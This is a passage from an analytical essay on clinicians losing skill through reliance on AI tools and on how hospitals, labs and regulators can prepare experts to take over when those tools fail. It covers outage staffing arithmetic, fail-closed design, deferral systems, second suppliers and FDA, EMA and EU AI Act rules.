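*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments that removed AI help partway through a task. In the first, participants solved 12 fraction problems, and half the participants had GPT-5 in a sidebar, preloaded with the solutions. The researchers then removed it without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The second experiment added a test of ability at the start, and the third used reading comprehension.

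| Task | People analysed | Correct: never had AI | Correct: lost AI | Skipped: never had AI | Skipped: lost AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 305 | 74% | 57% | 11% | 20% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 585 | 77% | 71% | 7% | 10% |
| Reading | 168 | 89% | 76% | 1% | 8% |

The first row exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but a person who couldn't do fractions could solve three by copying from GPT-5. The rule removed 43 people from the group without AI and only six from the group with it. In the second experiment, they excluded people based on the opening test instead, and the gap shrank from 17 points to 6. The difference in skipping was then small enough to be due to chance.

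How people used the AI seemed to matter. In the second experiment, those who mainly asked for answers later got 65% right, while those who asked for hints got 76%, about the same as people who had never had AI. But people chose how to use it, so those who asked for answers may have been less motivated from the start.

These results apply only partly to medicine. The participants had AI for about ten minutes, took the test immediately afterwards, and earned the same pay whether or not they were right. They still knew how to do fractions, but they had practised less than the other group in those ten minutes, and some had stopped trying. A doctor in an emergency department can't skip a patient, but she can end a search too early, as the Polish endoscopists may have done on their days without AI.

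### Physicists, dosimetrists and chemists

*From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reports a year-long study of staff who plan radiotherapy at a North American hospital system. To plan a treatment, doctors, medical physicists and planning specialists called dosimetrists choose beams and doses that destroy the tumour while sparing healthy organs. The 42 participants had just begun using an AI tool that proposes a plan.

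Planning became 15% faster, and the plans improved slightly. One dosimetrist, who used to draw up three or four candidate plans by hand, now often stopped at one or two. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand. During a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of them to make a plan without AI. They managed it but took longer than they used to.

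The study by Ehsan and colleagues is weaker evidence than the colonoscopy studies because it mostly recorded what people said about themselves, and its workshop exercise was informal and had no comparison group. It still helps to separate deskilling from dependence. One dosimetrist said that without the tool she would struggle to keep up with her caseload. That could be true even if she had lost no skill, if her caseload had grown to match the faster planning.

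Medical physicists are the closest these studies come to laboratory scientists. Chemists who use AI to choose compounds may be better protected, because experiments keep showing them their mistakes. A chemist who writes down her own guess before seeing the model's prediction learns within weeks which was right. If she only tests the model's choices, she learns how good the model is but gets little practice in choosing compounds herself. This is an inference from how people acquire skills, and it needs testing on chemists.

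### Practice without the tool

One of Ehsan's participants made at least one plan a week without AI, to stay in practice. Another ran a weekly bet in which the team predicted the tool's plan before running it, and whoever came closest won a coffee. The bet is easier to copy, because it takes a few minutes and the patient still gets the benefit of the tool.

Doctors can miss more adenomas when they work without AI. Suppose AI raises adenoma detection by 8 points, as in the meta-analysis of trials, and lack of practice lowers unaided detection by 6 points, as in Poland. A doctor who does one examination in 20 without AI then lowers her average detection rate by 0.4 points. If that practice prevents the whole loss of skill, her detection rate is 6 points higher whenever the tool is down. The benefit outweighs the harm only if the tool is down for more than a fifteenth of the time, or about 24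 days a year. Both figures are disputed, but few hospitals lose a tool for that long, so outages alone hardly justify regular practice on patients. Such practice is easier to justify if it also helps the doctor notice the tool's mistakes when it is running.

Radiologists can practise unaided reading at less risk to patients by reading each scan before they see the AI's marks. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of studies on finding lung nodules in CT scans, says that this order preserves their diagnostic skill. The patient still benefits from both readings. Reviewing the marks afterwards added an average of 78 seconds per scan, though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no increase.

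*Flight rules for clinical AI* suggests restricting trainees' access to AI until they have basic clinical competence. This is sensible for tools that supply a diagnosis, given the results in mathematics and programming. But it may go too far as a rule for every tool, since the endoscopists who trained with AI did better afterwards. A teaching hospital could instead restrict each tool according to how much of the trainee's task it performs.

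**Periodic testing.** Greengrass proposes regular tests with the AI switched off. He would keep records of how doctors reason with the tool separate from assessments of their competence, because doctors will hide their doubts if they expect to be judged on them.

Routine results are a poor substitute for such tests. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in one doctor's detection rate from 28.4% to 22.4%, a hospital would need about 820 of her unaided examinations from before the fall and 820 from after it. The whole Polish study, with 19 doctors, had fewer examinations than that. Recorded cases with known answers are more practical, because every recording can include a growth and every doctor can see the same recordings. They test whether a doctor recognises a growth on the screen, but not whether she steers the camera to the right place.

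### The comparison with pilots

Aviation faced this problem decades earlier and responded partly with training. Airline pilots must now pass regular simulator checks to keep flying. During these checks, an instructor makes systems fail and the pilot has to cope.

Medicine can copy the principle more easily than the practice. A flight simulator reproduces a failed engine closely enough for the pilot to rehearse the real response. Recorded scans and colonoscopies come fairly close to that, but a confused patient with four illnesses is much harder to simulate. A pilot also trains on one type of aircraft, whereas American hospitals that use AI report about nine different uses for it. If staff practised doing all of them manually, they would have little time left for patients. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* treats aviation as a template for what might happen in medicine. That is fair, because we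 can't tell from pilots' experience how fast a radiologist's skill fades.

### Skills that are not worth keeping

Hospitals have to choose which skills to maintain. Statisticians are not expected to practise long division in case their computers fail, and some people would similarly let many clinical skills go. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* describes one possible future in which doctors' core competence moves from memorising facts to checking and adapting what an AI produces. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that people are often more capable working with AI than they were before, and that research on earlier technologies gives little support to the fear of lost skills.

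Whether clinicians and scientists need to keep a skill depends on the fallback, the prepared way of continuing the work without the tool. If a ward plans for nurses to watch for sepsis themselves during an outage, the hospital has to maintain their ability to recognise it. If a drug company plans to send proteins to an outside laboratory when it loses its structure predictor, its own chemists don't need to know how to determine a structure. Some work can also wait. A clinic can postpone a screening colonoscopy until the tool is back, so a short outage gives it little reason to maintain its doctors' ability to detect polyps unaided.

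Silent failure is a much better reason to preserve unaided skill than a failure people notice. If a colonoscopy tool stops highlighting a certain kind of growth, the clinic won't postpone any procedures, because nobody knows there is a problem. The doctor will find the growth only if she sees it herself. Having doctors specialise in checking AI output would therefore reduce the skill they need by less than it seems to, at least in tasks like this one, where checking for omissions means searching the whole bowel again.

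## How to design a workflow so that experts can take over

The third premise of the argument from human oversight is that the expert has the staff, time and information to do the work. A radiologist who reads X-rays well without AI still can't take over if nobody tells her that the tool has stopped, if she can't open the images, or if there are far more than she can read. A hospital has to arrange most of this in advance, because once the tool has failed, it is too late to hire radiologists or copy records from a server that no longer responds.

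### One takeover from start to finish

Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays a day. An AI tool drafts a report on each one and a radiologist checks the draft. On Monday the supplier updates the tool, and it begins to miss small collapsed lungs. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) describes much of what should happen next. The Council is a US coalition of hospitals, drug companies, insurers and technology suppliers. Its guide collects their advice but offers no data on how well it works.

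Somebody has to collect experts' reports of errors and add them up. A radiologist may notice that she has added a collapsed lung to three drafts in one shift, but not know that a colleague on another shift has corrected two more. Specific complaints help most. According to Mint, Mount Sinai doctors who objected to a tool for drafting replies to patients could point to particular drafts. In one, a patient who had asked for a walker or cane was told that the system couldn't help. In another, a patient with a headache was told that the cause could be anything from something minor to a brain tumour.

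Somebody on duty must then be able to stop the tool. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends steps short of a full shutdown, such as restricting what goes into the tool or removing some of its functions, with a plan for continuing care at each step. If the X-ray department knew that the fault affected only chest X-rays, it could turn off those drafts and keep the ones for wrists and ankles. On Thursday afternoon nobody knows this, so it is safer to stop all the drafts and restore the wrist and ankle drafts after a check. Before anyone restarts the software, staff should save some of the faulty drafts and the version number, because the supplier will need them to find the cause.

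The hospital now has to tell the radiologists on shift, the shift after them, the doctors who have acted on reports since Monday, and the supplier. A radiologist working through a list of scans may not read an email for hours, so the notice should appear on the screen where she reads the scans. It should include what the tool misses and when the problem began. The supplier may also warn the hospital, if another hospital noticed the fault earlier. The Council suggests contracts that give suppliers between two and 24 hours to report an incident, depending on severity.

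To take over, the radiologist needs the images, the patients' histories and any earlier scans. She also needs a list of the X-rays that have no report and those whose report began as a faulty draft. The hospital can produce this list only if it recorded which version of the AI tool wrote each draft. The software should hide the faulty drafts from her, since people find a wrong suggestion hard to ignore.

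*Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (Ghosh, Gullapalli and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened without such records in a trial of HeartSteps, an app that encourages exercise. Step counts sometimes arrived too late, so the algorithm used estimates instead. The real counts later overwrote the estimates, and the researchers could no longer reconstruct which numbers the algorithm had used for each decision. A hospital that overwrites provisional test results in the same way can't work out afterwards which patients had a wrong risk score.

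The radiologists read fewer X-rays, starting with emergencies, while the supplier restores the previous version of the tool. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends checking that the update has not reset any settings and retesting even a version that worked last week, because the systems around it may have changed. It also advises hospitals to decide in advance what counts as an "all-clear" and to watch the tool more closely for a while after it returns.

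The retest needs enough X-rays that are known to show a collapsed lung. If the restored version finds the collapsed lung in all of 100 such X-rays, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3%. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300, and a single hospital may not have that many with small collapsed lungs.

A useless tool can also pass a test that counts only missed cases. *KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) describes a prototype that sorts patients' written messages in Kinyarwanda, the main language of Rwanda, into critical, urgent and routine. To pass its acceptance test, a model had to recognise at least 95% of critical messages. One version recognised 97.5%, but it also labelled 7,633 of 7,793 urgent messages critical. All the test messages were variations on nine sentences, so these figures don't show how accurate the model would be with real patients. But the flaw in the test is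 general, since a tool that called every chest X-ray abnormal would never miss a collapsed lung.

### 1,000 X-rays without the tool

How much work the radiologists can do without AI depends on how much time it was saving them. Samir Abboud, head of emergency radiology at Northwestern Medicine, told Mint that he could dictate an X-ray report in as little as 75 seconds and that checking an AI draft takes him about 45 seconds.

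At 45 seconds each, 1,000 X-rays take 12.5 hours of reading time. A department with exactly that much staff can read only 600 without the tool, so 400 go unread each day. After three days offline, 1,200 are waiting. When the tool returns, the same staff can only just keep up with new X-rays, and the backlog stays at 1,200 until the department finds more hours. If it adds 10%, or an hour and a quarter a day, it can read 100 extra X-rays a day and needs 12 days to catch up. In general,

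days to catch up = days offline × (1 − time with AI ÷ time without AI) ÷ spare capacity,

which here is 3 × 0.4 ÷ 0.1. The number of X-rays does not appear in the formula, so a small hospital with the same reading times and the same share of spare staff would also need 12 days.

The department would do better with the extra hours all the time, because it could then use them during the outage too. The table shows what happens in a three-day outage at different staffing levels.

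| Reading hours staffed every day | X-rays read per day without AI | Unread after three days | Days to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 600 | 1,200 | Never |
| 13.75 (10% spare) | 660 | 1,020 | 10.2 |
| 15 (20% spare) | 720 | 840 | 4.2 |
| 17.5 (40% spare) | 840 | 480 | 1.2 |
| 20.8 (67% spare) | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The bottom row shows the staffing the department needed before it had the tool. If the department had kept all those staff, it could lose the tool without any backlog. It came to depend on the tool when it cut staff hours or reassigned them to other work.

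These sums are based on one radiologist's account of his own speed, and "as little as 75 seconds" is presumably close to his best. If his colleagues average 100 seconds without AI, they can read only 450 X-rays a day, and they may be even slower if they have not dictated a full report for a year. CT scans take much longer than X-rays. The sums also don't account for differences between shifts, although a night shift with one radiologist has far less capacity for extra work.

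Other omissions make the estimate too pessimistic. Radiologists can stay late, emergency doctors can look at their own patients' X-rays before a report arrives, and the hospital can postpone routine imaging. An unread X-ray also does not necessarily harm a patient. If 300 of the 1,000 daily X-rays are urgent, the department needs only six and a quarter hours to read them, so the 400 left unread can all be routine. This works only if somebody can tell which X-rays are urgent. If the tool sorted the X-rays as well as drafting the reports, the department loses both functions when it fails.

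The largest omission concerns silent failures. By the time the radiologist raised the alarm on Thursday, the faulty version had drafted up to 4,000 reports. Rereading all of those X-rays without AI would take 83 hours, more than six full days of the department's reading time. Once the supplier restores a working version, the hospital could run it on the same 4,000 X-rays and have radiologists reread only the ones on which the two versions disagree. If they disagree on 3%, rereading those 120 X-rays would take two and a half hours. This would not find a collapsed lung that both versions missed.

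### Stop, simplify or carry on with a warning

A tool that fails closed stops and hands the task to a person when it can't give a trustworthy answer. A tool can also be designed to switch to a simpler method or keep showing its output with a warning. Designers have to choose one of these responses before the tool fails, and the right choice depends mainly on the consequences of a wrong answer and whether a person is free to step in.

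KinyaMed originally searched the patient's message for keywords whenever no AI model was available. Bayizere found that this method caught only a small minority of critical messages and sent most critical messages to the routine queue with a confident label. The script for that test is missing from the project's records, so he reports the direction of the result without the exact rates. He removed the keyword matcher, and if the model is missing or takes too long to answer, KinyaMed now returns an error with instructions for staff to triage by hand and records no urgency level.

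Bayizere wants the system to fail closed, meaning that it stops and shows an error, because nobody triages a patient whom the system appears to have triaged already. In a hypothetical batch of 100 messages, ten are critical. The keyword matcher recognises two of the ten, and a nurse who reads all 100 messages recognises eight. If the nurse trusts the matcher's labels, eight critical patients end up in the wrong queue, compared with two if she sees an error and reads everything. But at two minutes a message, reading them all takes her more than three hours, and if no nurse is free, nobody reads them. Failing closed therefore protects patients only if the hospital has staff to take over the work.

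When this error occurs, KinyaMed also doesn't save the patient's description of her symptoms, so the nurse has to ask for it again. Not saving it avoids a half-finished record that looks like a completed triage, but delays the takeover. A system could instead save the description in a separate list marked "not assessed".

A simple method is safer if it can move patients up the queue but never down. KinyaMed has a place for rules that would force messages containing certain words into the critical queue, and its database rejects any rule that lowers a patient's urgency. In the example, the two critical patients whom the keywords catch would move to the front, and the nurse would still read the other messages. The word list is empty because no clinician has approved one. A badly chosen word could fill the front of the queue with minor cases and delay the critical ones behind them. For the same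 reason, when the model runs but is unsure, KinyaMed compromises by placing the message behind the critical ones and ahead of the urgent ones.

This design is untested with patients, since nobody has used KinyaMed in a health centre. Oralytics, an app for people at risk of dental disease, did have a trial with real participants. Twice a day, an algorithm used data from an electric toothbrush to decide whether to prompt them to look after their teeth. Some data arrived late because people had docked the toothbrush badly or the connection had failed, and some never arrived because the toothbrush could not store them. When the algorithm could not get the data it needed, Ghosh and colleagues had the software choose among the available options at random, with equal probability, a fallback that would make no sense in triage.

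This was sensible because little was at stake. A wrong decision might cause minor annoyance from a needless prompt or one poor brushing from a missing one. Stopping the app would also have left gaps in the trial's data. Since the researchers knew the probability of each random choice, they could still use those decisions to study whether prompts work. Ghosh and colleagues do not report how often the fallback ran, so it is unclear whether it affected people's teeth.

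A simple method can also be right when the stakes are very high, if stopping is dangerous. The Health Sector Coordinating Council puts AI-controlled ventilators and insulin pumps in its highest risk class. When the AI fails, a ventilator has to sound an alarm and continue on fixed settings that a clinician has chosen, because it can't switch off while waiting for a doctor.

A tool with a known, limited fault can stay in use with a warning if users can easily check for the fault. If an AI scribe starts misspelling the names of medicines, a notice asking doctors to check each name preserves most of the tool's benefit. But the software should withhold a sepsis score based on yesterday's blood tests, because a nurse can't recalculate it in her head. A warning also has to distinguish between cases. A banner that appears above every draft for a month doesn't show the reader which draft is wrong.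 The traffic lights that helped physicians resist errors planted in ChatGPT's output changed colour from case to case.

These responses begin only after the software detects a problem. Bayizere once loaded a KinyaMed model without its tokenizer, the component that turns words into numbers the model can process. No error appeared, but the model treated every word as unknown and gave much the same answer to every message, with probabilities that looked normal. He now uses a test program that counts the words the tokenizer recognises and raises an alarm if there are too few. A hospital could run a similar check whenever a tool starts by giving it a few cases with known answers.

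### Handing over one case at a time

A person can take over before a tool fails completely. Deferral systems decide for each patient whether to rely on the AI or ask a clinician. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Scaraggi, Passarella and Conti, 2026) describes one called CoDoC (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow). An AI model analyzes a medical image and produces a confidence score. A second AI system uses the score to decide whether to accept the model's answer or send the image to a clinician.

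The method works if the model and the clinician are good at different cases. The following invented figures for 1,000 scans show how:

| Model's confidence | Scans | Model would get wrong | Clinician would get wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 700 | 7 | 21 |
| Medium | 200 | 16 | 10 |
| Low | 100 | 30 | 10 |
| All | 1,000 | 53 | 41 |

If the system accepts the model's answer when confidence is high and sends the other 300 scans to the clinician, the total is 7 + 10 + 10 = 27 errors. That is fewer than the model or the clinician would make alone, and the clinician reads 70% fewer scans.

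Tests of real systems support this. In detecting breast cancer and tuberculosis, CoDoC needed fewer human readings and had better specificity (it wrongly flagged a smaller share of healthy people) than workflows in which one or two clinicians read every image. Scaraggi and colleagues also describe a system for finding pneumonia on chest X-rays that passed low-confidence cases to a group of radiologists and did better on average than the AI or the radiologists alone. Dividing the cases may work better than having a person and a tool judge each case together. Scaraggi and colleagues cite an analysis of 370 experimental results, which found that such combinations did worse on average than the better of the two alone.

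Deferral fails when the model is wrong and confident. In the example, suppose the hospital buys a new scanner, and the model now gets 10% of its high-confidence scans wrong instead of 1%. Its errors on those scans rise from 7 to 70, and the total rises from 27 to 90, more than twice as many as the clinician would make alone. She can't correct the extra errors because the system never shows her those scans. She still receives 300 scans a day, so she can't detect the problem from her workload either.

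Checking whether the model's answer is stable might catch such errors. Bayizere found that KinyaMed's model assigned a different urgency level to 31.5% of messages when they were written in capitals and to 21.0% when they contained a single typing error. He proposes running the model on both the original message and a slightly altered copy, and sending the message to a person if the answers differ. He has not built this check, which would double the computing work. He says its main weakness is that it would miss cases where the model gives the same wrong answer twice.

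A better safeguard is to send clinicians a random sample of the confident cases as well. Reading 5% of the 700 high-confidence scans would add 35 scans a day to the clinician's workload, using up some of the time that deferral had saved. Before the new scanner arrived, she and the model would disagree on about ten of these a week, mostly because of her own mistakes. Afterwards they would disagree on about 30, and the hospital would probably notice the increase within a week or two.

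The more work a deferral system saves, the harder it is for experts to take over from it. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a system for measuring liver scarring that reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by between 73.7% and 92.0%. If a hospital adjusted its staffing to those figures and then lost the system, its radiologists would have about four to 12 times as many livers to assess.

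The clinician also needs to know why a case has come to her. Scaraggi and colleagues mention a language model that sends uncertain cases to a person, along with a short list of reasons for and against the diagnosis. The list should save her time, but it also shows her the tool's reasoning before she has formed her own view, which tends to make people defer to the tool.

### Fallbacks that exist only on paper

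Shelby (2026) argues in *The AI Resilience Gap* that a fallback is not a control if an organisation has documented it but not resourced it. For example, it would not be enough for a hospital to write "a radiologist will read the X-rays" in a plan. In his view, human oversight counts as protection only if the organisation has staff for the manual work who can still do it without the AI and practise often enough to maintain that ability.

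Shelby, writing about British financial firms, describes an invented bank that replaces its fixed rules for spotting suspicious payments with a machine-learning model and then scraps the rules. The bank's records may still list a fallback, but nobody could carry it out. In another invented example, a company introduces an AI assistant for customers and keeps a call centre that could handle all the questions. The danger comes later, when a manager sees that few customers are calling and cuts the call centre's staff, just as the X-ray department cut its hours to 12.5.

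The paper makes a conceptual argument and offers no data on whether firms that follow it cope better with failures. Its central claim is also slightly too strong. An X-ray department with no spare staff can still read 600 X-rays a day, which is much better than none. Whether that is enough depends on a limit the hospital should set beforehand. British financial regulators call such a limit an impact tolerance, the greatest acceptable disruption to a service. Shelby would extend it to cover wrong as well as missing output.

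Suppose the hospital's limit is one hour for urgent X-rays and two days for routine ones. If there are 300 urgent X-rays a day and radiologists read the routine ones in order of arrival, the longest routine wait after a three-day outage is about 1.7 days. The hospital can meet both limits without spare staff, provided enough radiologists are on duty at each hour for the urgent X-rays. After a five-day outage, the longest routine wait is 2.9 days, so the fallback is no longer adequate. A plan should therefore state who will do the work and how long the fallback can last.

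Hospitals can practise to find out whether experts can take over when an AI tool fails. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends tabletop exercises, in which staff and suppliers talk through an imagined failure, before a tool goes into use and regularly afterwards. Staff might discover in such an exercise that nobody on the night shift knows how to switch the tool off, but they can't learn from it how fast radiologists read scans without the tool.

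To measure how fast its radiologists read without AI drafts, the department has to run a drill with the drafts turned off. At Abboud's speeds, one radiologist would read 48 X-rays in an hour without the drafts, instead of 80 with them. Reading the other 32 with AI afterwards would take only 24 minutes, and the department would have its own figure to use in place of Abboud's 75 seconds per X-ray. The tool can keep drafting reports during the drill, hidden from the radiologist, so that a colleague can compare them with her reports and catch anything she missed. A drill at night would be more informative than one on a weekday morning, when extra help is close by.

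### Copies, fixed versions and second suppliers

A fallback is useless if it stops working along with the tool. In the pilot study of MiWaves, an app to help young adults use less cannabis, the AI algorithm and the software that delivered its messages ran on the same machine. Ghosh and colleagues report that both crashed when the machine ran short of memory. A hospital's offline copy of its patients' medication lists, allergies and recent results therefore has to be on separate equipment, and staff must be able to open it without the usual login system, which may also be down.

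The copy also has to be recent. If the hospital refreshes it every four hours, it will be two hours old on average when an outage begins. That hardly matters for allergies but could matter a great deal for a potassium level. Each value should show when it was measured, so that nobody mistakes an old result for a new one.

Keeping a model at a fixed version prevents an unannounced update from changing a tool that staff have tested. The Health Sector Coordinating Council advises hospitals to sign contracts that let them delay or refuse updates, get a test copy of each new version, and return to the old one. It suggests 30 days' notice of ordinary updates, 72 hours' notice of security patches, and at least 12 to 18 months' notice before a vendor withdraws a product. With these terms, the hospital in the example could have tested the update on stored X-rays before Monday.

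A fixed version gradually becomes less suitable as patients and equipment change, and refusing security patches creates a different risk. A contract also wouldn't have kept Claude Fable 5 running once the US government had ordered its suspension. The hospital should at least record every change. When the MiWaves team found that its algorithm was getting the time of day wrong, it corrected the fault during the study and gave the new version its own number, so researchers can tell which version made each decision.

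The natural way to prepare for the withdrawal of an AI model is to have a second supplier. Shelby recommends placing a layer of software between an organisation's own systems and the AI model, so that its technicians can replace one model with another without rebuilding everything. This solves the technical problem, but the hospital still needs to test the replacement on its own cases and repeat the test whenever either supplier changes its model. A second supplier that hasn't been tested since the contract began offers little practical protection.

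The two suppliers may also share a weakness, for example if two AI scribes use the same language model. Suppose each product is down 1% of the time. If their failures are independent, both are down at once 0.01% of the time. If half of each product's downtime comes from a cloud service that both use, both products are down at once at least 0.5% of the time, or 50 times as often. The Council recommends asking suppliers to disclose which outside models and services they rely on.

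Laboratories have an easier task than hospitals, because most of their work can wait and the conventional methods still exist. A company that screens compounds with Boltz-2 can keep docking software and someone who can use it. Docking did about as well as Boltz-2 overall in the three screens that Kim and colleagues examined. Few hospital fallbacks have been compared so directly with the tool they would replace. For protein structures, the company can save every prediction it has used and arrange for a laboratory to determine structures by experiment. For toxicity, it can keep its cell and animal tests.

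Work that involves many documents is harder to move back to people. If a drug company loses access to its language model with 4,000 side-effect reports left to sort, and a trained reader needs five minutes for each, one person would need 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work, to read them all. The company needs to train several readers before it loses the model.

### Paying for staff who may not be needed

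To read all 1,000 X-rays without AI, the department needs eight hours and 20 minutes more reading time a day than when the tool works. Keeping that extra time available every day takes about 3,040 hours a year. If the tool is down for three days in the year, the department uses 25 of those hours, so it pays for about 122 hours for each hour it needs. Full standby therefore makes sense only if the delays it prevents are very serious.

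Partial cover is better value. With 20% more staff than it needs on a normal day, the department would still have 840 unread X-rays after a three-day outage, but it would catch up in about four days. It could also pay radiologists to be on call, which costs much less than having them present. On-call staff work well when a single hospital has a failure, but they are less reliable when a shared supplier fails and every hospital in the city phones the same people.

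In their spare hours, the extra radiologists can read the random sample of confident cases, do some of their reading without the tool to maintain their skill, or give a second opinion on difficult scans. These benefits may make 20% spare capacity worth having even if the tool never goes down.

Some tools need no standby. Northwestern had AI review a million scans from one year, according to Mint. It flagged 70 that people had not marked for follow-up, and doctors who checked those manually found that five of the patients needed more care. If that tool stopped for three days, the hospital could run it on the stored scans afterwards, and few patients would notice the delay. Shelby's method is to rank tools by how much the service depends on them and how hard they are to replace, and to spend most on those that are both critical and irreplaceable.

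The evidence for these practices is uneven. Researchers have measured the accuracy of deferral systems and of docking, and a randomised trial supports showing doctors how uncertain an answer is. None of these studies tested what happens to patients when a tool fails and people take over. University Radiology's experience of keeping data in more than one system is encouraging, but nobody compared it with that of a practice using only one. The case for drills, fixed versions, second suppliers and spare staff rests on the judgement of people who run such systems and on calculations like those above.

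Judgement alone is enough to justify measures that take little time or money. An hour's drill takes 24 minutes of reading time from the X-ray department, and recording which version wrote each draft costs almost nothing. But a hospital with nine AI tools could not afford a second supplier and a full standby team for each, and there is no good evidence yet on which of them would save the most patients.

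## Who must prepare for failures and report them

The fourth premise of the argument from human oversight is that the expert has the authority to override the tool. Even a hospital with spare radiologists, offline records and a rehearsed drill can leave a faulty tool running because nobody on the shift has permission to turn it off.

A doctor can usually disregard a tool's answer about her own patient, but she can rarely stop the tool for everyone. The radiologist who notices the missed collapsed lungs can correct her own draft reports, but her colleagues will keep receiving faulty ones until someone with wider authority stops the tool. A law could specify who that person is and require the hospital to prepare for the days after the tool is stopped. Most AI rules focus instead on whether the tool is accurate.

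### The FDA's seven steps for drug developers

The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) is draft advice for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It uses two hypothetical drugs as examples. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so all participants in earlier trials stayed in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use a model to identify low-risk participants who can go home. Drug B comes in vials, and an AI system checks the fill level of every vial from camera images.

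1. The company states the question the model will help to answer, such as which participants can safely go home.
2. It describes the context of use, meaning exactly what the model does and what other evidence counts. For Drug A the model alone decides. For Drug B, staff also measure the volume in a sample of vials from each batch.
3. It assesses the model risk, which combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequences of a wrong decision. The consequences are serious for both drugs, but the sample reduces the camera system's influence. The FDA rates the risk as high for Drug A and medium for Drug B.
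4. It plans how to show that the model is credible, with stricter tests for riskier models.
5. It carries out the plan.
6. It reports the results and any departures from the plan.
7. It decides whether the model is good enough, and the FDA may disagree. If the model falls short, the company can add other evidence, test more rigorously, introduce controls, change the modelling approach, or narrow or abandon the use.

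The fourth step includes the sensible advice that if a person will check the model's output, the company should test the person and the model together. Testing the model alone would not show whether the person follows its wrong advice, as doctors did in the experiments with planted errors.

None of the steps requires the company to say what it will do if it loses the model. For Drug A, the trial can easily go back to keeping everyone in hospital overnight if it still has the beds. For Drug B, the company would have only its sample of vials to rely on. If it measures 50 vials and 1% of the batch is underfilled, it will find no underfilled vials about 60% of the time.

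The FDA's draft also recommends monitoring models that stay in use, with a schedule for measuring performance and a threshold for retesting. But it doesn't cover drug discovery, so it offers no guidance to a company that relies on a structure predictor or a compound screen.

The draft is not binding either. It uses "should" only to mark a recommendation, though R&D World's *Bridging the gap between AI innovation and compliance* describes the FDA's recent guidance as requiring certain controls. In mid-2026 the FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* page still listed the January 2025 text, and the agency does not appear to have issued a final version.

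Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that the commissioner, the chief AI officer and the acting chief information officer have all left. The acting commissioner calls AI a top priority. Tala Fakhouri, whom the draft lists as an FDA contact, said it was unclear who now leads the agency-wide work. The FDA (2026) now calls AI "Super Intelligence" under an executive order, so a search for the old term may miss a final version of the draft.

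A drug company may still have to prepare for losing a model, because its other legal deadlines continue to apply. The FDA notes in the draft that companies remain responsible for reporting side effects whatever technology they use. US rules allow 15 calendar days to report a side effect that is serious and unexpected. The company that lost its language model with 4,000 reports left to sort faces 333 hours of reading. That period includes about 11 working days, or 88 hours per reader, so the company needs at least four trained readers, and more if some reports had already been waiting.

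### Rules for medicines in Europe

On 14 January 2026 the FDA and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) published ten joint principles, which Jones Day's *EMA And FDA Align On Good AI Practice In Drug Development* (2026) describes as high-level and voluntary. They cover early research, which the FDA's draft leaves out. The headings in the FDA's *Guiding Principles of Good AI Practice in Drug Development* include a clear context of use, data governance and life cycle management, but none is about working without the tool.

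The European Commission's draft Annex 22, published in July 2025, would be much stricter. It would add AI to the EU's rules on good manufacturing practice, which inspectors enforce in medicine factories. For tasks that directly affect patient safety or product quality, manufacturers could use only models that stay fixed in use and always give the same output for the same input. They could not use chatbots or other generative tools for these tasks. A model would have to perform at least as well as the procedure it replaces, and the manufacturer would have to keep checking that new data resemble the data used in testing.

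Annex 22 is about accuracy too. The fallback requirement comes from Annex 11, the 2011 rules on computer systems, which don't mention AI. For systems that support critical processes, a manufacturer should arrange a manual or alternative system, decide how quickly the fallback must be ready, and document and test it. These rules apply to a camera system that inspects vials, whether or not it contains AI, because it is a computer system.

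### Authority over clinical tools

The EU's AI Act comes closest to writing the fourth premise into law. Under Article 14, suppliers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system safely. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also suspend the system if it has reason to think using it is dangerous.

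A hospital may be able to stop a tool without having staff who can take over its work. Article 15 mentions backup plans as one way to make a system robust, but does not require a hospital to keep such staff. The X-ray department could comply with Article 14 and still fall further behind each day after stopping the tool. A court might read "support" in Article 26 as including enough staff, but the Act doesn't state this explicitly.

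The EU has also postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act, including sorting emergency patients by urgency, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

In the United States, the FDA's authority depends on whether a tool counts as a medical device. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016. To qualify, the software must not analyse medical images, and clinicians must be able to review the basis for its recommendations independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software. The exemption assumes that clinicians who can check the recommendations will do so effectively. The physicians who used CORA, the dermatology tool, could check its sources, but some of its wrong answers still misled them.

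For software that does count as a device, the FDA lets suppliers agree future updates with it in advance. According to R&D World, the supplier describes the planned changes, how it will make and test them, and their likely impact. It can then release each update without a new application. Suppliers can therefore repair a model faster when it drifts, but a hospital's tool can also change without a new FDA review.

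In August 2026 the FDA asked for comments on devices that use generative AI. According to *FDA In Flux* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Mintz, the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before such a device goes on sale in exchange for more monitoring afterwards. Clinicians would review samples of the output, and suppliers would repeat their benchmark tests. The FDA acknowledges that a device's underlying model may be hard to examine when a company other than the supplier built it.

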